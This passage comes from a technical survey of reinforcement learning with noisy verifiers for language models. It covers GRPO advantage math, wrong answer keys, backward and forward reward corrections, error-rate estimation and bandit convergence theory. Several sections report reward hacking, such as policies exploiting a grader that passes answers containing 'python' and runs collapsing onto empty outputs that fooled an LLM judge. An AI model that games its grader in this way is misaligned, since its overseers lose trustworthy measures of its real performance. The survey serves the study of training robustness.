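| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | $J = 0.1$ | 65.7 | 35.0 |

Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since Llama-3.2-3B did better with more noise, scoring 52.6% at $J = 0.3$ and 51.0% at $J = 0.7$.

### Why the losses differ so much

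How much reward noise harms training depends partly on which verdicts flip together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested this in *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, using coding tasks graded by unit tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, reversing all the verdicts in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while reversing only 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

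The way GRPO computes advantages may explain this. Reversing every verdict in a group flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens to 10% of groups, 90% of the updates point the right way and 10% the opposite way, which leaves 80% of the average signal at any pass rate. Flipping 10% of individual verdicts also gives $J = 0.8$, but on hard tasks it inflates the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, so at a true pass rate of 5% GRPO keeps only 50% of the signal.

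Flipping individual verdicts also creates reward differences in groups that had none. When all eight rollouts in a group are wrong, the policy learns nothing from them. Flipping all eight verdicts doesn't change this, because the rewards are still identical. But if only one verdict is flipped, that wrong rollout gets an advantage of +2.65. At a flip rate of 10%, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one flip.

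The training budget and the KL penalty also affect final accuracy. In the simple model without division by the standard deviation, which matches Dr. GRPO, learning takes $1/J$ times as many steps, or ten times as many at $J = 0.1$. El Mansouri and colleagues gave every condition the same number of passes through the data and kept a KL penalty throughout. Slow learning therefore appeared as low final accuracy, and the penalty lowered the accuracy that even unlimited training could have reached. Their main runs also omitted clipping. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points, so part of the reported loss may come from the training setup. From the same test, El Mansouri and colleagues concluded that clipping steadies the updates but does not remove the effect of the errors.

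None of this explains why two models trained with the same error rates and method lost 0.2 and 27.4 points on the same benchmark. Clean training may have barely improved Llama-3.2-3B, leaving little gain for noise to erase. The published comparison doesn't include starting scores, so it can't confirm or rule this out.

Another experiment suggests that the theory is incomplete. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics with noisy rewards; their default error rates give $J = 0.7$. They then tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions not used in training. Accuracy fell from 73.9% to 43.9%, whereas training with clean rewards left it at 73.9%. If the noise only slowed the learning of mathematics, as the theory predicts, accuracy on science questions should not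 have fallen. The theory's equations describe the average update and leave out the variation among individual updates. This variation may have caused the drop, although the experiment does not isolate its effect.

### Wrong answer keys and errors a policy can learn

Random flips may be a poor model of real graders, whose errors often repeat. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied one source of repeated errors, wrong answer keys. A wrong key affects every rollout on its question, but not in the same way, because it rewards one particular wrong answer.

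Zhu and Kang began with a training set from Shao and colleagues, whose work on random rewards is covered in a later section. The answer keys were supposed to be wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but when Zhu and Kang checked 20 by hand, eight were right. They then had one language model list every valid answer to each problem, compared the keys with those lists using a symbolic checker, and had a second model look for equivalent answers in other formats. They therefore discarded 16.4% of the set. In a final sample of 100, they found no mistakes in the second model's judgements, which means its error rate is at most about 3%, with 95% confidence.

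They trained the same model with GRPO on the 12,769 remaining problems. When every answer key was wrong, the model scored 9.0 points below the clean run on MATH-500, and 10.0 and 8.5 points below it on two sets of competition problems, AIME and AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

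These keys are harmful because the policy already tends towards them. A wrong key makes $J$ negative on its question, as the previous section explained, and $J$ falls further the more often the policy's wrong answers match the key. Such matches are common when the key comes from the model's own mistakes, so the policy earns reward easily and becomes more confident in errors it was already making. Zhu and Kang measured a 149% higher average training reward on the wrong keys, while the variety of the policy's output fell by 9%. When allowed several attempts per problem, the trained model also solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

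When the answer keys were random integers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8% below the untrained model's, depending on the benchmark. By the reasoning above, these keys should be nearly harmless, because the policy almost never matches them, so $J$ is close to zero and most groups contain only fails. Accidental matches are a plausible cause of the drop. In the groups of 16 that Zhu and Kang used, a single pass receives an advantage of +3.87, so each accidental match reinforced a guess.

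Naturally occurring errors in answer keys do similar harm. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 tasks sampled from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries. Across five models, training on the original versions gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

Whether a policy can learn to trigger an error makes a further difference. Egashira and colleagues, who rigged an arithmetic grader to pass any answer containing "python", also tested random errors and other triggers. Gupta and Joshi summarize the outcomes:

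- Random errors mostly delayed learning, although one model (OLMo) ended lower when half of all correct answers failed.
- The "python" trigger cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.
- Passing any answer that opened with "Certainly" left accuracy stuck at 64.3%.
- A trigger that worked only half the time did not take hold, because rollouts containing it scored too little above the rest.

The damage tracked how much higher rollouts with the trigger scored than those without it, multiplied by how often the untrained policy produced the trigger. Neither quantity can be inferred from a grader's overall error rate before training.

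A fixed error does not always do damage, however. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a policy on MBPP's original tests, which accept some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the observed training reward rose by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.20. The false positives did not grow over 800 steps, so the policy apparently never learned to seek them out. In another study in the survey, training with language model judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than when it started. A judge that is 81% accurate on both correct and wrong answers has $J = 0.62$, and random error at that level should not make a policy worse on average, so the judges' errors were probably not random.

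### The backward correction

If a designer knows the error rates, the obvious remedy is to change the scores so that their averages come out right. El Mansouri and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both build on this idea, which Wang and colleagues had brought into reinforcement learning as the *surrogate reward*. For pass-or-fail scores, it requires two numbers: a value $a$ to use when the grader passes a rollout, and a value $b$ to use when it fails one. A correct rollout should average 1 and a wrong one 0:

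$$(1-\rho^-)\,a + \rho^-\,b = 1, \qquad \rho^+ a + (1-\rho^+)\,b = 0$$

The solution is $a = (1-\rho^+)/J$ and $b = -\rho^+/J$. A single formula covers both cases:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{J}$$

Cai and colleagues call this the *backward correction* because it reverses the grading errors. With $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14. A correct rollout passes 80% of the time, so its average corrected reward is $0.8 \times 1.29 - 0.2 \times 0.14 = 1$. For more than two reward levels, Wang and colleagues multiply the list of possible rewards by the inverse of the confusion matrix to get surrogate rewards. On five Atari games, they report that estimated surrogate rewards improved a PPO agent's average score by 84.6% at an error rate of 10%, and by 80.8% at 30%.

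The correction adds no information about any particular rollout. It only stretches the scores, and the scatter stretches with them. For a correct rollout, the variance of the surrogate reward is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r \mid r^* = 1) = \frac{\rho^-(1-\rho^-)}{J^2}$$

and for a wrong one, $\rho^+$ replaces $\rho^-$ in the numerator. As $J$ approaches zero, the variance grows without limit:

| $\rho^+$ | $\rho^-$ | $J$ | Value of a pass | Value of a fail | Standard deviation for a correct rollout |
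|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.29 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.33 | −1.00 | 1.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.00 | −4.00 | 5.00 |

In the bottom row, the true reward is either 0 or 1, but each estimate of it is either 6 or −4. Wang and colleagues suggest blending the surrogate with the observed reward, which adds some bias but reduces the scatter. Small mistakes in the estimated error rates also matter more as $J$ shrinks. If the true $J$ is 0.1 and the designer's estimate is 0.05, every corrected reward difference is twice as large as it should be.

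### How group normalization cancels the correction

Inserting the backward correction into ordinary GRPO changes nothing. Take the group of eight with two passes from the start of the report. Under a perfect-grader formula, each pass received an advantage of +1.73. After correction, the two passes score 1.29 and the six fails −0.14, so the mean is 0.21 and the standard deviation 0.62. The advantage of a pass is then $(1.29 - 0.21)/0.62$, which is again 1.73 before rounding. Subtracting the mean removes any constant that the correction added, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any factor by which it multiplied:

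$$\frac{(c\,\tilde r_i + d) - (c\,\bar r + d)}{c\,s} = \frac{\tilde r_i - \bar r}{s} \qquad (c > 0)$$

Cai et al. and El Mansouri et al. both recognized this and worked around it. Cai et al. compare each corrected reward with the average for the other rollouts in its group, then divide the difference by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the group's standard deviation.

Dr. GRPO only subtracts the mean, so the correction's constant cancels but the division by $J$ remains, and the corrected advantage is $(\tilde r_i - \bar r)/J$. With one pair of error rates for all tasks, this is equivalent to training on the uncorrected rewards with a learning rate $1/J$ times as large and a KL penalty of weight $J\beta$ instead of $\beta$. A designer could make both changes through ordinary tuning, without any theory of noise. El Mansouri and colleagues' main comparisons include no uncorrected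 run with a lighter penalty or larger steps, so they can't show whether the correction does better than such tuning.

For GRPO itself, El Mansouri and colleagues estimate the standard deviation that the scores would have had without errors. They take the variance of the corrected rewards in the group and subtract the part that grading errors are expected to contribute:

$$Z = \widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\hat r) - \frac{\bar{\hat r}\,\rho^-(1-\rho^-) + (1-\bar{\hat r})\,\rho^+(1-\rho^+)}{J^2}$$

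Here $\bar{\hat r}$ is the group's average corrected reward, which estimates the true pass rate. They then divide by $\sqrt Z$. With a true pass rate of 50% and error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.505. Errors account for 0.255 of this, and the remaining 0.25 is the variance of the true rewards.

That calculation uses long-run averages, and results in a small group can differ greatly from them. With error rates of 0.4 and 0.5 and groups of eight, $Z$ is positive only when three, four or five rollouts pass. In every other mixed group the estimated variance is negative, which is impossible for a real variance. The algorithm then substitutes a small positive constant, and dividing by its square root can make the advantages enormous. El Mansouri and colleagues tested this version only with milder noise.

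Their results with GRPO contain an accidental check on how much these experiments vary. One condition used the corrected reward but divided by its own standard deviation, which by the algebra above is the same update as no correction:

| Grader for Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K | No correction (%) | Corrected reward, own standard deviation (%) | Corrected reward, $\sqrt Z$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial errors, $J = 0.7$ | 75.7 | 75.4 | 77.9 |
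| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | 76.5 | 72.8 | 79.1 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4 | 73.1 | 75.2 |

The middle column should match the one to its left apart from chance, but for the second grader it is 3.7 points lower. El Mansouri and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that correcting the mean alone does harm, although under their own theory it has no effect. The drop is more likely to be random variation between runs, and it is larger than any of the gains from the full correction (2.2, 2.7 and 2.8 points). Those gains all have the same sign, however, which counts in the method's favour.

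### The forward correction

False positive rates are often hard to estimate, and the backward correction needs them. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a second method, which leaves the rewards alone and multiplies each rollout's parameter change by a weight:

$$w = \tilde r - (1-\rho^-)$$

A pass gets a weight of $\rho^-$, and a fail gets $-(1-\rho^-)$. With the same error rates as before, these are +0.2 and −0.8. A correct rollout passes 80% of the time, so its average weight is $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$. A wrong rollout passes 10% of the time, so its average weight is $0.1 \times 0.2 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = -0.7$, which is $-J$. On average, training directly lowers the probability of wrong rollouts only, but since probabilities must add up to one, correct rollouts gain the probability that wrong ones lose. The formula doesn't use $\rho^+$ or divide by $J$, so the weights stay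 small however noisy the grader is.

The proof that this average update points in the right direction is sound, but it would hold for any constant in place of $1-\rho^-$. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that adding the same number to every rollout's weight does not affect the average update. The plain noisy update already points in the right direction under random error. The forward correction does change how training treats a finite group. Ordinary GRPO ignores a group in which every rollout fails, while the forward correction gives each of those rollouts a weight of −0.8.

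Cai and colleagues also deliberately gave both methods wrong error rates. The true rates were 0.1 and 0.2, and the assumed ones ranged from 0 to 0.2 for $\rho^+$ and from 0.1 to 0.3 for $\rho^-$. The backward correction kept working when they assumed too little noise but got worse when they assumed too much, because assuming more noise makes $J$ smaller, which magnifies every reward. Results for the forward correction hardly changed. They present this as robustness, but the same result would be expected if the exact error rate matters little and the benefit comes from replacing group normalization.

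### Estimating the error rates during training

In practice, the designer has to estimate the error rates $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$. Wang and colleagues collect repeated rewards for the same state and action, infer the true reward from them, and count how often the observed reward differs from it. This method cannot detect an error that occurs every time. It also needs repeated rewards for the same output, and a language model rarely writes the same long rollout twice.

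Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate by rechecking a sample of rejections:

1. Grade every rollout with the usual rule-based checker.
2. Send each rejected rollout, with a probability of 10%, to a second grader. They use TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.
3. Divide the number of overturned rejections by 0.1 to estimate how many false negatives there are among all rejections.
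4. Divide that estimate by itself plus the number of passes. This gives $\hat\rho^-$, on the assumption that every pass is correct.
5. Average the result with earlier estimates, giving the newest one a weight of 10%, so that it can follow the policy as it changes.

For example, suppose a batch of 1,024 rollouts has 400 passes and 624 rejections. The second grader examines 62 of the rejections and overturns 10. That implies about 100 false negatives among the 624, so $\hat\rho^- = 100/(100+400) = 0.2$. In one training run, the procedure called the second grader about 8,300 times.

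The second grader's mistakes affect the estimate. If it wrongly accepts 10% of the 524 answers that should be rejected, about 52 correct rejections are counted as false negatives, and $\hat\rho^-$ rises from 0.2 to 0.28.

El Mansouri and colleagues measure both rates before training. They set aside 20% of the dataset, damage half of its correct answers by altering numbers or adding bugs to code, and count how often the grader passes the damaged answers and fails the intact ones. On GSM8K this gave 747 answers of each kind. They found $\rho^+ = 0.020$ and $\rho^- = 0.392$ for AceMath-7B-RM, and 0.53 and 0.233 for a reward model that scored code. By their formula, the number of answers needed to guarantee a given precision grows with $1/J^2$. Estimating $J$ to within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 1,800 answers of each kind at $J = 0.7$ and about 88,000 at $J = 0.1$. More seriously, artificially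 damaged answers may be easier to spot than the policy's own mistakes, in which case the true false positive rate would be higher than the measured one.

An estimate also has to divide by the right total. Cai and colleagues audited 500 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found 52 false negatives and no false positives from a rule-based checker. A language model judge made 81 false negatives and 168 false positives on the same problems. The figures that Gupta and Joshi give for this audit (10.4%, 16.2% and 33.6%) are therefore shares of all 500 answers, whereas $\rho^-$ and $\rho^+$ are shares of only the correct or only the wrong ones. The distinction changes the picture considerably. If $n$ of the 500 answers were correct, the judge's signal factor was

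$$J = 1 - \frac{168}{500-n} - \frac{81}{n}$$

which is never greater than 0.04. On this sample, the judge's verdicts carried almost no information.

### Measured gains

When errors are added to rewards artificially, correcting for them usually recovers part of the lost accuracy. In El Mansouri and colleagues' Dr. GRPO runs at $J = 0.3$, correction raised Qwen3-0.6B from 62.2% to 68.3% on GSM8K and Qwen3-4B from 24.9% to 31.6% on MATH. With clean rewards, the models scored 74.3% and 52.2%. In four runs, corrected noisy rewards did better than clean ones. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, scored 65.7% with clean rewards and 71.0% with corrected noisy ones at $J = 0.7$. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may also act as regularization, a restraint on training that helps a model generalize, but variation between runs could also produce a gap of that size.

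With real reward models and no injected errors, correction raised GSM8K scores under Dr. GRPO by 2.3 to 6.7 points. On APPS, a set of programming problems, correction raised one model's score from 9.0% to 10.5% and the other's from 8.6% to 8.7%.

Cai and colleagues tested the forward correction with a real rule-based checker and the rechecking procedure. They trained four models and averaged each model's accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. These averages were 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the checker's uncorrected rewards. When the models had eight attempts at each problem, two improved and two got slightly worse.

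One comparison condition used the rechecking without the forward correction, so that an overturned rejection simply became a pass. This corrected some wrong rejections, but three of the four models did worse than with the plain checker. TinyV's own false positives may be responsible. Rechecking only a random tenth of the rejections could also do harm. If the checker rejects eight correct rollouts for the same formatting reason, ordinary GRPO ignores the group. If the second grader happens to recheck and pass just one of them, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven, equally correct, get −0.38, so an error that had been harmless now changes the policy.

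Correction brought a much larger gain when the errors depended on format. Cai and colleagues marked 45% of correct answers as wrong if they were in risky formats, such as decimals, and 5% if they were in standard ones. They also marked 20% of wrong answers as correct. The same solution always received the same verdict. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% before training and 17.6% after training on these rewards. It reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction.

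This success is odd because both corrections used a single pair of error rates that did not describe the actual errors. $J$ was also positive for every format, so uncorrected training should not have made the model worse. The uncorrected run used GRPO's normal group normalization, while the corrected runs did not. An uncorrected run without group normalization would show how much of the 14-point improvement came from correcting for error rates.

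### Where the corrections fail

Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction, Dr. GRPO and three other modified algorithms with half of the answer keys wrong. All of them performed about as well as plain GRPO, and the best scored more than 3 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on clean data. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed even when it was given the true error rates.

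This failure follows from the formulas. When a question's answer key is wrong, a correct answer always fails and a wrong answer that matches the key passes. The backward correction gives the correct answer $-\rho^+/J$ and the wrong one $(1-\rho^+)/J$, so the wrong answer still scores higher as long as the assumed $J$ is positive. The forward correction gives the wrong answer a positive weight and the correct one a negative weight. The update needs to change direction only on questions with wrong keys, and an average error rate over all questions doesn't identify them.

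Correction likewise fails to remove errors that depend on the solution, and the backward correction enlarges them. In the earlier example, a crowded machine wrongly failed 1% of fast solutions and 20% of slow ones. If both kinds are equally common and no wrong solution passes, a designer would measure $\rho^- = 0.105$ and $J = 0.895$. After correction, fast solutions receive an average reward of 1.11 and slow ones 0.89. The overall average is 1, as intended, but the gap between the two equally correct kinds has grown from 0.19 to 0.21. Cai and colleagues derive the general form of this leftover bias, which is the covariance, among equally correct rollouts, between the grader's errors and the features that make a rollout more or less likely. They recommend fixing the grader when superficial features predict its verdicts.

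Errors within a group can also be correlated. With the correlation of 0.53 between checker failures in groups of eight, a group averages out grading errors about as well as 1.7 independent rollouts would. GRPO has some protection, since subtracting the group mean cancels any error that affects the whole group equally. The forward correction removes this protection. Suppose a checker rejects every correct answer on 20% of tasks and none on the rest. The measured false negative rate is 0.2, and the average weight of a correct rollout over all tasks is zero, as the theory requires. But every correct rollout gets −0.8 on the faulty tasks and +0.2 on the others. On a task where the checker rejects every rollout, the resulting updates cancel over many groups, but each group's update makes the sampled rollouts less likely, even if all eight were correct.

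## How lucky passes are reinforced

The corrections in the previous section are meant to fix the average update, but a training run computes each update from only a few rollouts and then samples from the changed policy. A wrong answer that passes by luck can therefore change which answers the policy samples next, even if the effects of such passes would cancel out over an unlimited number of samples.

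### Eight wrong answers and one pass

When all eight rollouts in a group are wrong, a perfect grader causes no update. A grader that randomly passes 5% of wrong answers fails all eight in $0.95^8 \approx 66\%$ of such groups and passes at least one in the other 34%.

Most of these groups contain exactly one false pass. GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and gives the other seven −0.38 each. The lucky wrong answer is therefore reinforced as strongly as a policy's first real solution to a hard task. A single pass in a group of $G$ rollouts gets an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, which grows with group size. Larger groups are also more likely to contain a false pass, and with 16 wrong answers the chance of at least one rises to 56%.

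Some training systems discard groups in which every rollout has the same score. Gupta and Joshi give DAPO, a relative of GRPO, as an example. When all eight answers in a group are wrong, this filter discards the group if the grader correctly fails them all, but keeps it if the grader passes one by mistake.

### How many passes are correct

On hard tasks, wrong rollouts far outnumber correct ones, so even a small false positive rate can produce more false passes than true ones. With true pass rate $p$, the share of passing rollouts that are correct is

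$$P(r^*=1 \mid \tilde r=1) = \frac{p\,(1-\rho^-)}{p\,(1-\rho^-) + (1-p)\,\rho^+}$$

Suppose the policy solves a task 2% of the time, and the grader passes 5% of wrong solutions ($\rho^+ = 5\%$) and fails 10% of correct ones ($\rho^- = 10\%$). Of 1,000 rollouts, 20 are correct, and 18 of those pass. The other 980 are wrong, and 49 of those pass. Only 18 of the 67 passing rollouts, or 27%, are correct, even though the grader has a fairly high signal factor of 0.85.

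| True pass rate | Correct share of passes, $\rho^+ = 5\%$ | Correct share of passes, $\rho^+ = 1\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 31% |
| 2% | 27% | 65% |
| 5% | 49% | 83% |
| 20% | 82% | 96% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |

(Both columns use $\rho^- = 10\%$.)

At a true pass rate of 2%, 85% of groups of eight rollouts contain no correct answer. About 43% of all groups contain a pass and so produce an update, and in two thirds of those the update reinforces only wrong answers.

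Real graders may also make more errors on hard tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based grader that worked without reference answers and rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of its problems, but only 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter. If $\rho^-$ were 49% in the example above, only 17% of passes would be correct.

### When false passes cancel

In this example, the average update still points in the right direction because the signal factor is positive. In 63% of groups with one correct rollout, only that rollout passes, and it receives the full +2.65.

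The effects of false passes cancel on average if the grader spreads the passes evenly over wrong answers. In a group of eight wrong answers with one false pass, each rollout is equally likely to receive it. For every +2.65 that a kind of wrong answer receives, it gets on average seven penalties of −0.38, which cancel it. But the penalties arrive in later groups, so they cancel the reward only over many groups, and only if the policy barely changes in the meantime.

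The cancellation fails completely if the grader tends to pass wrong answers that share a form. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a language model judge graded mathematics answers. Five of ten training runs with different random seeds collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs, which also made up 88% of the judge's false positives. This is reward hacking, but the split between the runs suggests that chance helped decide which policies learned to exploit the judge's errors.

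The effect of random reward errors depends on how similar the wrong answers are. If all eight are nearly identical, the bonus and the seven penalties act on the same behaviour and cancel immediately. If seven use method B and one uses method A, a single false pass lands on B seven times out of eight, and A's rollout gets −0.38. One time in eight it lands on A's rollout, which gets +2.65. The average for A is zero, but after a few such groups the balance between the two methods depends mostly on luck.

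Large steps make that luck harder to undo, because a method that loses most of its probability is rarely sampled again. Clipping only partly protects against this, because it limits the change in each token's probability, not in the whole rollout's. If an update makes each of 500 tokens 1% more likely, that exact rollout becomes about 145 times as likely. Any single rollout starts with a tiny probability, so this increase matters mainly when the first few tokens determine the whole approach.

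The alternatives may also come up too rarely to compete. A run that goes through its data twice with groups of eight makes 16 attempts at each task, and a method that the policy tries 2% of the time has a 28% chance of appearing at all among them. Shared parameters reduce this problem, because a method that suits many tasks gets feedback from all of them. But they also spread mistakes from one task to others, which may be why Zhu and Kang's random answer keys lowered accuracy.

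### Early commitment

The theory of how a policy settles too early comes mostly from *bandits*, simplified problems in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Each option has an average reward, and only what the learner has learned carries over between rounds. For a language model, an option roughly corresponds to one way of solving a task.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that the baseline can decide whether a policy gets stuck. They studied the *natural policy gradient*, a method that makes larger changes to options the policy rarely picks. If the policy picks option $a$ and receives reward $r$, the method changes that option's parameter by

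$$\Delta\theta_a = \alpha\,\frac{r-b}{\pi(a)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $b$ the baseline and $\pi(a)$ the option's current probability. With a low baseline, $r-b$ is positive even for poor options, so whatever the policy tries becomes more likely. The policy then tries it again and strengthens it further. Chung and colleagues call this *committal* behaviour. With a high baseline, $r-b$ is often negative, and the policy moves away from what it has just tried. Learning is slower, but the policy is less likely to get stuck.

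A baseline can change which option a policy settles on even when the variance of the updates stays the same, so the usual explanation, that baselines reduce variance, is incomplete. Chung and colleagues showed this by comparing two baselines with exactly the same variance, 0.5 above and 0.5 below the one that minimizes it, on a problem whose three options had rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. All 15 runs with the higher baseline ended at the best option, but some runs with the lower baseline and some with the minimum-variance baseline settled on the option with reward 0.7. They also proved that in a three-option problem like this one, the minimum-variance baseline can leave the policy stuck on a worse option at any step size, while another baseline with higher variance leads to the best option with certainty.

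Larger step sizes make the policy more likely to settle on a worse option. In a problem with two options paying 1 and 0, Chung and colleagues set the baseline to −1 and ran 100 trials at each of three step sizes. The policy settled on the option paying 0 in 5%, 14% and 22% of trials as the step size increased. Learning also failed in a maze of four rooms, where the agent had to pass smaller prizes to reach the largest one. With the lowest baseline, the agent ended up following a policy that reached no prize.

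*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) gives a general condition that an algorithm must meet to be certain of finding the best option. If the algorithm keeps drawing the same inferior option, and the probability of drawing anything else shrinks like $1/t^\kappa$ after $t$ draws, the exponent $\kappa$ is called the *committal rate*. The probability of never leaving the inferior option is then roughly the product of $(1 - 1/t^\kappa)$ over all later draws. If $\kappa$ is above 1, that product stays above zero, so some runs never leave. The committal rate must therefore be at most 1 for every inferior option.

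Plain policy gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1, while the natural policy gradient's is infinite. In a small example, two options start out equally likely, the inferior one pays 0.5, the learning rate is 1, and there is no baseline. After ten draws of the inferior option in a row, plain policy gradient gives it a probability of 91%, and the natural policy gradient gives it 99.7%. The natural policy gradient has about a 24% chance of drawing the inferior option every time, forever. Plain policy gradient has about a 7% chance of drawing it the first ten times, and the chance of an unbroken run approaches zero as the run gets longer.

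Mei and colleagues also proved a trade-off between speed and certainty. In a broad class of algorithms with no outside information about which option is best, any algorithm that converges on the best option faster than at a rate of $1/t$ must sometimes fail to find it. They suggest running a fast algorithm several times and keeping the best run, which works if the runs' true quality is known.

All of these failures can happen without a grading error, because the luck comes from which option the policy happens to draw. Mei and colleagues state that their rewards contain no noise and count this as a significant limitation. A false pass adds another source of luck to the same feedback loop, but their theorems do not show how much.

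GRPO has some protection against early commitment because it subtracts the group's mean score, which estimates the policy's average reward. In Chung and colleagues' three-option problem, every run with the policy's true average as its baseline reached the best option. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the natural policy gradient converges to the best option with this baseline, and attributes the benefit to less aggressive updates rather than lower variance.

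If all eight rollouts use the same option, subtracting the group mean also makes their advantages sum to zero, so the policy doesn't change however the grader scores them. An inferior option can gain only in a group that also contains another option. A long run of identical draws therefore can't strengthen it, but a false pass in a mixed group can. Once an option fills nearly every group, it is rarely compared with alternatives. If the alternatives have a combined probability of 1%, they appear in only about 8% of groups of eight.

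Chung and colleagues' remedy is to sample from a different policy that keeps every option above a minimum probability, and to reweight the rewards to compensate. The minimum can shrink during training, as long as it shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt t$. Enforcing a minimum is easy with three options but much harder for a language model, which has no list of all the ways to solve a task.

### What the convergence guarantees assume

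Later work is more encouraging about plain policy gradient. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, proved that it finds the best option with probability 1, even when rewards are noisy and the learning rate never decreases. The proof relies on how the update behaves near certainty. When the policy picks option $a$ and receives reward $r$, it changes that option's parameter by

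$$\Delta\theta_a = \eta\,(1-\pi(a))\,r$$

As $\pi(a)$ approaches 1, the factor $1-\pi(a)$ shrinks both the update and the noise in it. The probabilities of the other options therefore cannot fall faster than about $1/t$, so the policy keeps sampling each of them infinitely often.

That result required a very small learning rate. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves convergence for any constant learning rate. In its simulations of a problem with four options, where the earlier theorem would have required a learning rate below about 0.00007, all ten runs at a rate of 1 and all ten at a rate of 10 converged quickly. At a rate of 100, one run in ten was still far from the best option after a million steps, and at 1,000, three in ten were. The theorem guarantees that these runs will eventually recover, but it doesn't bound how long that will take.

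The assumptions behind these guarantees also limit what they mean for language models. The guarantees cover a single repeated choice, with a separate parameter for each option and fresh, bounded rewards from a fixed distribution. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends them to options that share parameters linearly, under further conditions. The best option in these theorems is the one with the highest average observed reward, so a repeatable grading error can make a worse option count as the best.

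The proofs also assume that no two options have the same average reward. *Small steps no more* conjectures that this assumption is unnecessary, but pass-or-fail grading routinely violates it. All correct solutions have a true reward of 1, and under random error they also have the same average observed reward. A guarantee that the policy will reach the best option doesn't establish which of several tied options it will keep.

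How quickly a policy learns depends on the *gap*, the difference in average reward between the best option and the next best. For two options, *Does stochastic gradient really succeed for bandits?* (Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the learning rate has a sharp threshold proportional to the gap. The total reward lost grows only with the logarithm of time when the learning rate is below this threshold, but can grow much faster in some problems when it is above.

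With more than two options, the learning rate may have to be far smaller. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studied a problem with one best option, a second that is almost as good, and many bad ones. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the probabilities of the two good options, $\Delta$ the gap between them, and $R$ the policy's current average shortfall from the best reward. The log odds of the best option against the runner-up then grow on average at the rate

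$$\eta\,\big[\pi_2\Delta + (\pi_1-\pi_2)\,R\big]$$

The first term reflects the real difference in quality. The second favours whichever option is already more probable, because the policy samples that option more often and so credits it more often for beating the bad ones. Suppose luck has given the best option a probability of 4% and the runner-up 6%, the best option's reward is 0.01 higher than the runner-up's, and every other option's reward is 1 lower than the best. The first term is then 0.0006 and the second about −0.018, so the runner-up's lead has 30 times the effect of the best option's higher quality.

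By the time the bad options have disappeared, one of the two good ones has nearly all the probability. The policy has in effect chosen between them at random, and because the gap between them is small, training corrects a wrong choice very slowly. Lattimore proves that avoiding this can require a learning rate proportional to the square of the gap, which for a gap of 0.01 means a rate on the order of 0.0001 instead of 0.01. The proof treats learning as a continuous process and needs many bad options. In Lattimore's step-by-step simulations, the problem appeared with many options but apparently not with three. A companion paper, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026), proves that ordinary step-by-step training performs well when the learning rate is small enough, but the safe rate again shrinks with the square of the smallest gap.

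A hard coding task can have the same structure, where a couple of approaches work and many fail. If one approach happens to get more of the few early passes, its lead can grow even when grading is perfectly accurate. Rad and colleagues' model of average updates leaves out this randomness.

### The hot stove effect

Bad luck can mislead a learner for longer than good luck. Denrell and March called this the *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), a study of how people and organizations learn from experience. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. A learner who has a bad experience with an option avoids it, and so never collects the evidence that would correct the bad impression. After a good experience, the learner tries the option again and finds out how good it really is. Overestimates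 therefore tend to be corrected while underestimates remain, and learners end up undervaluing options with variable results.

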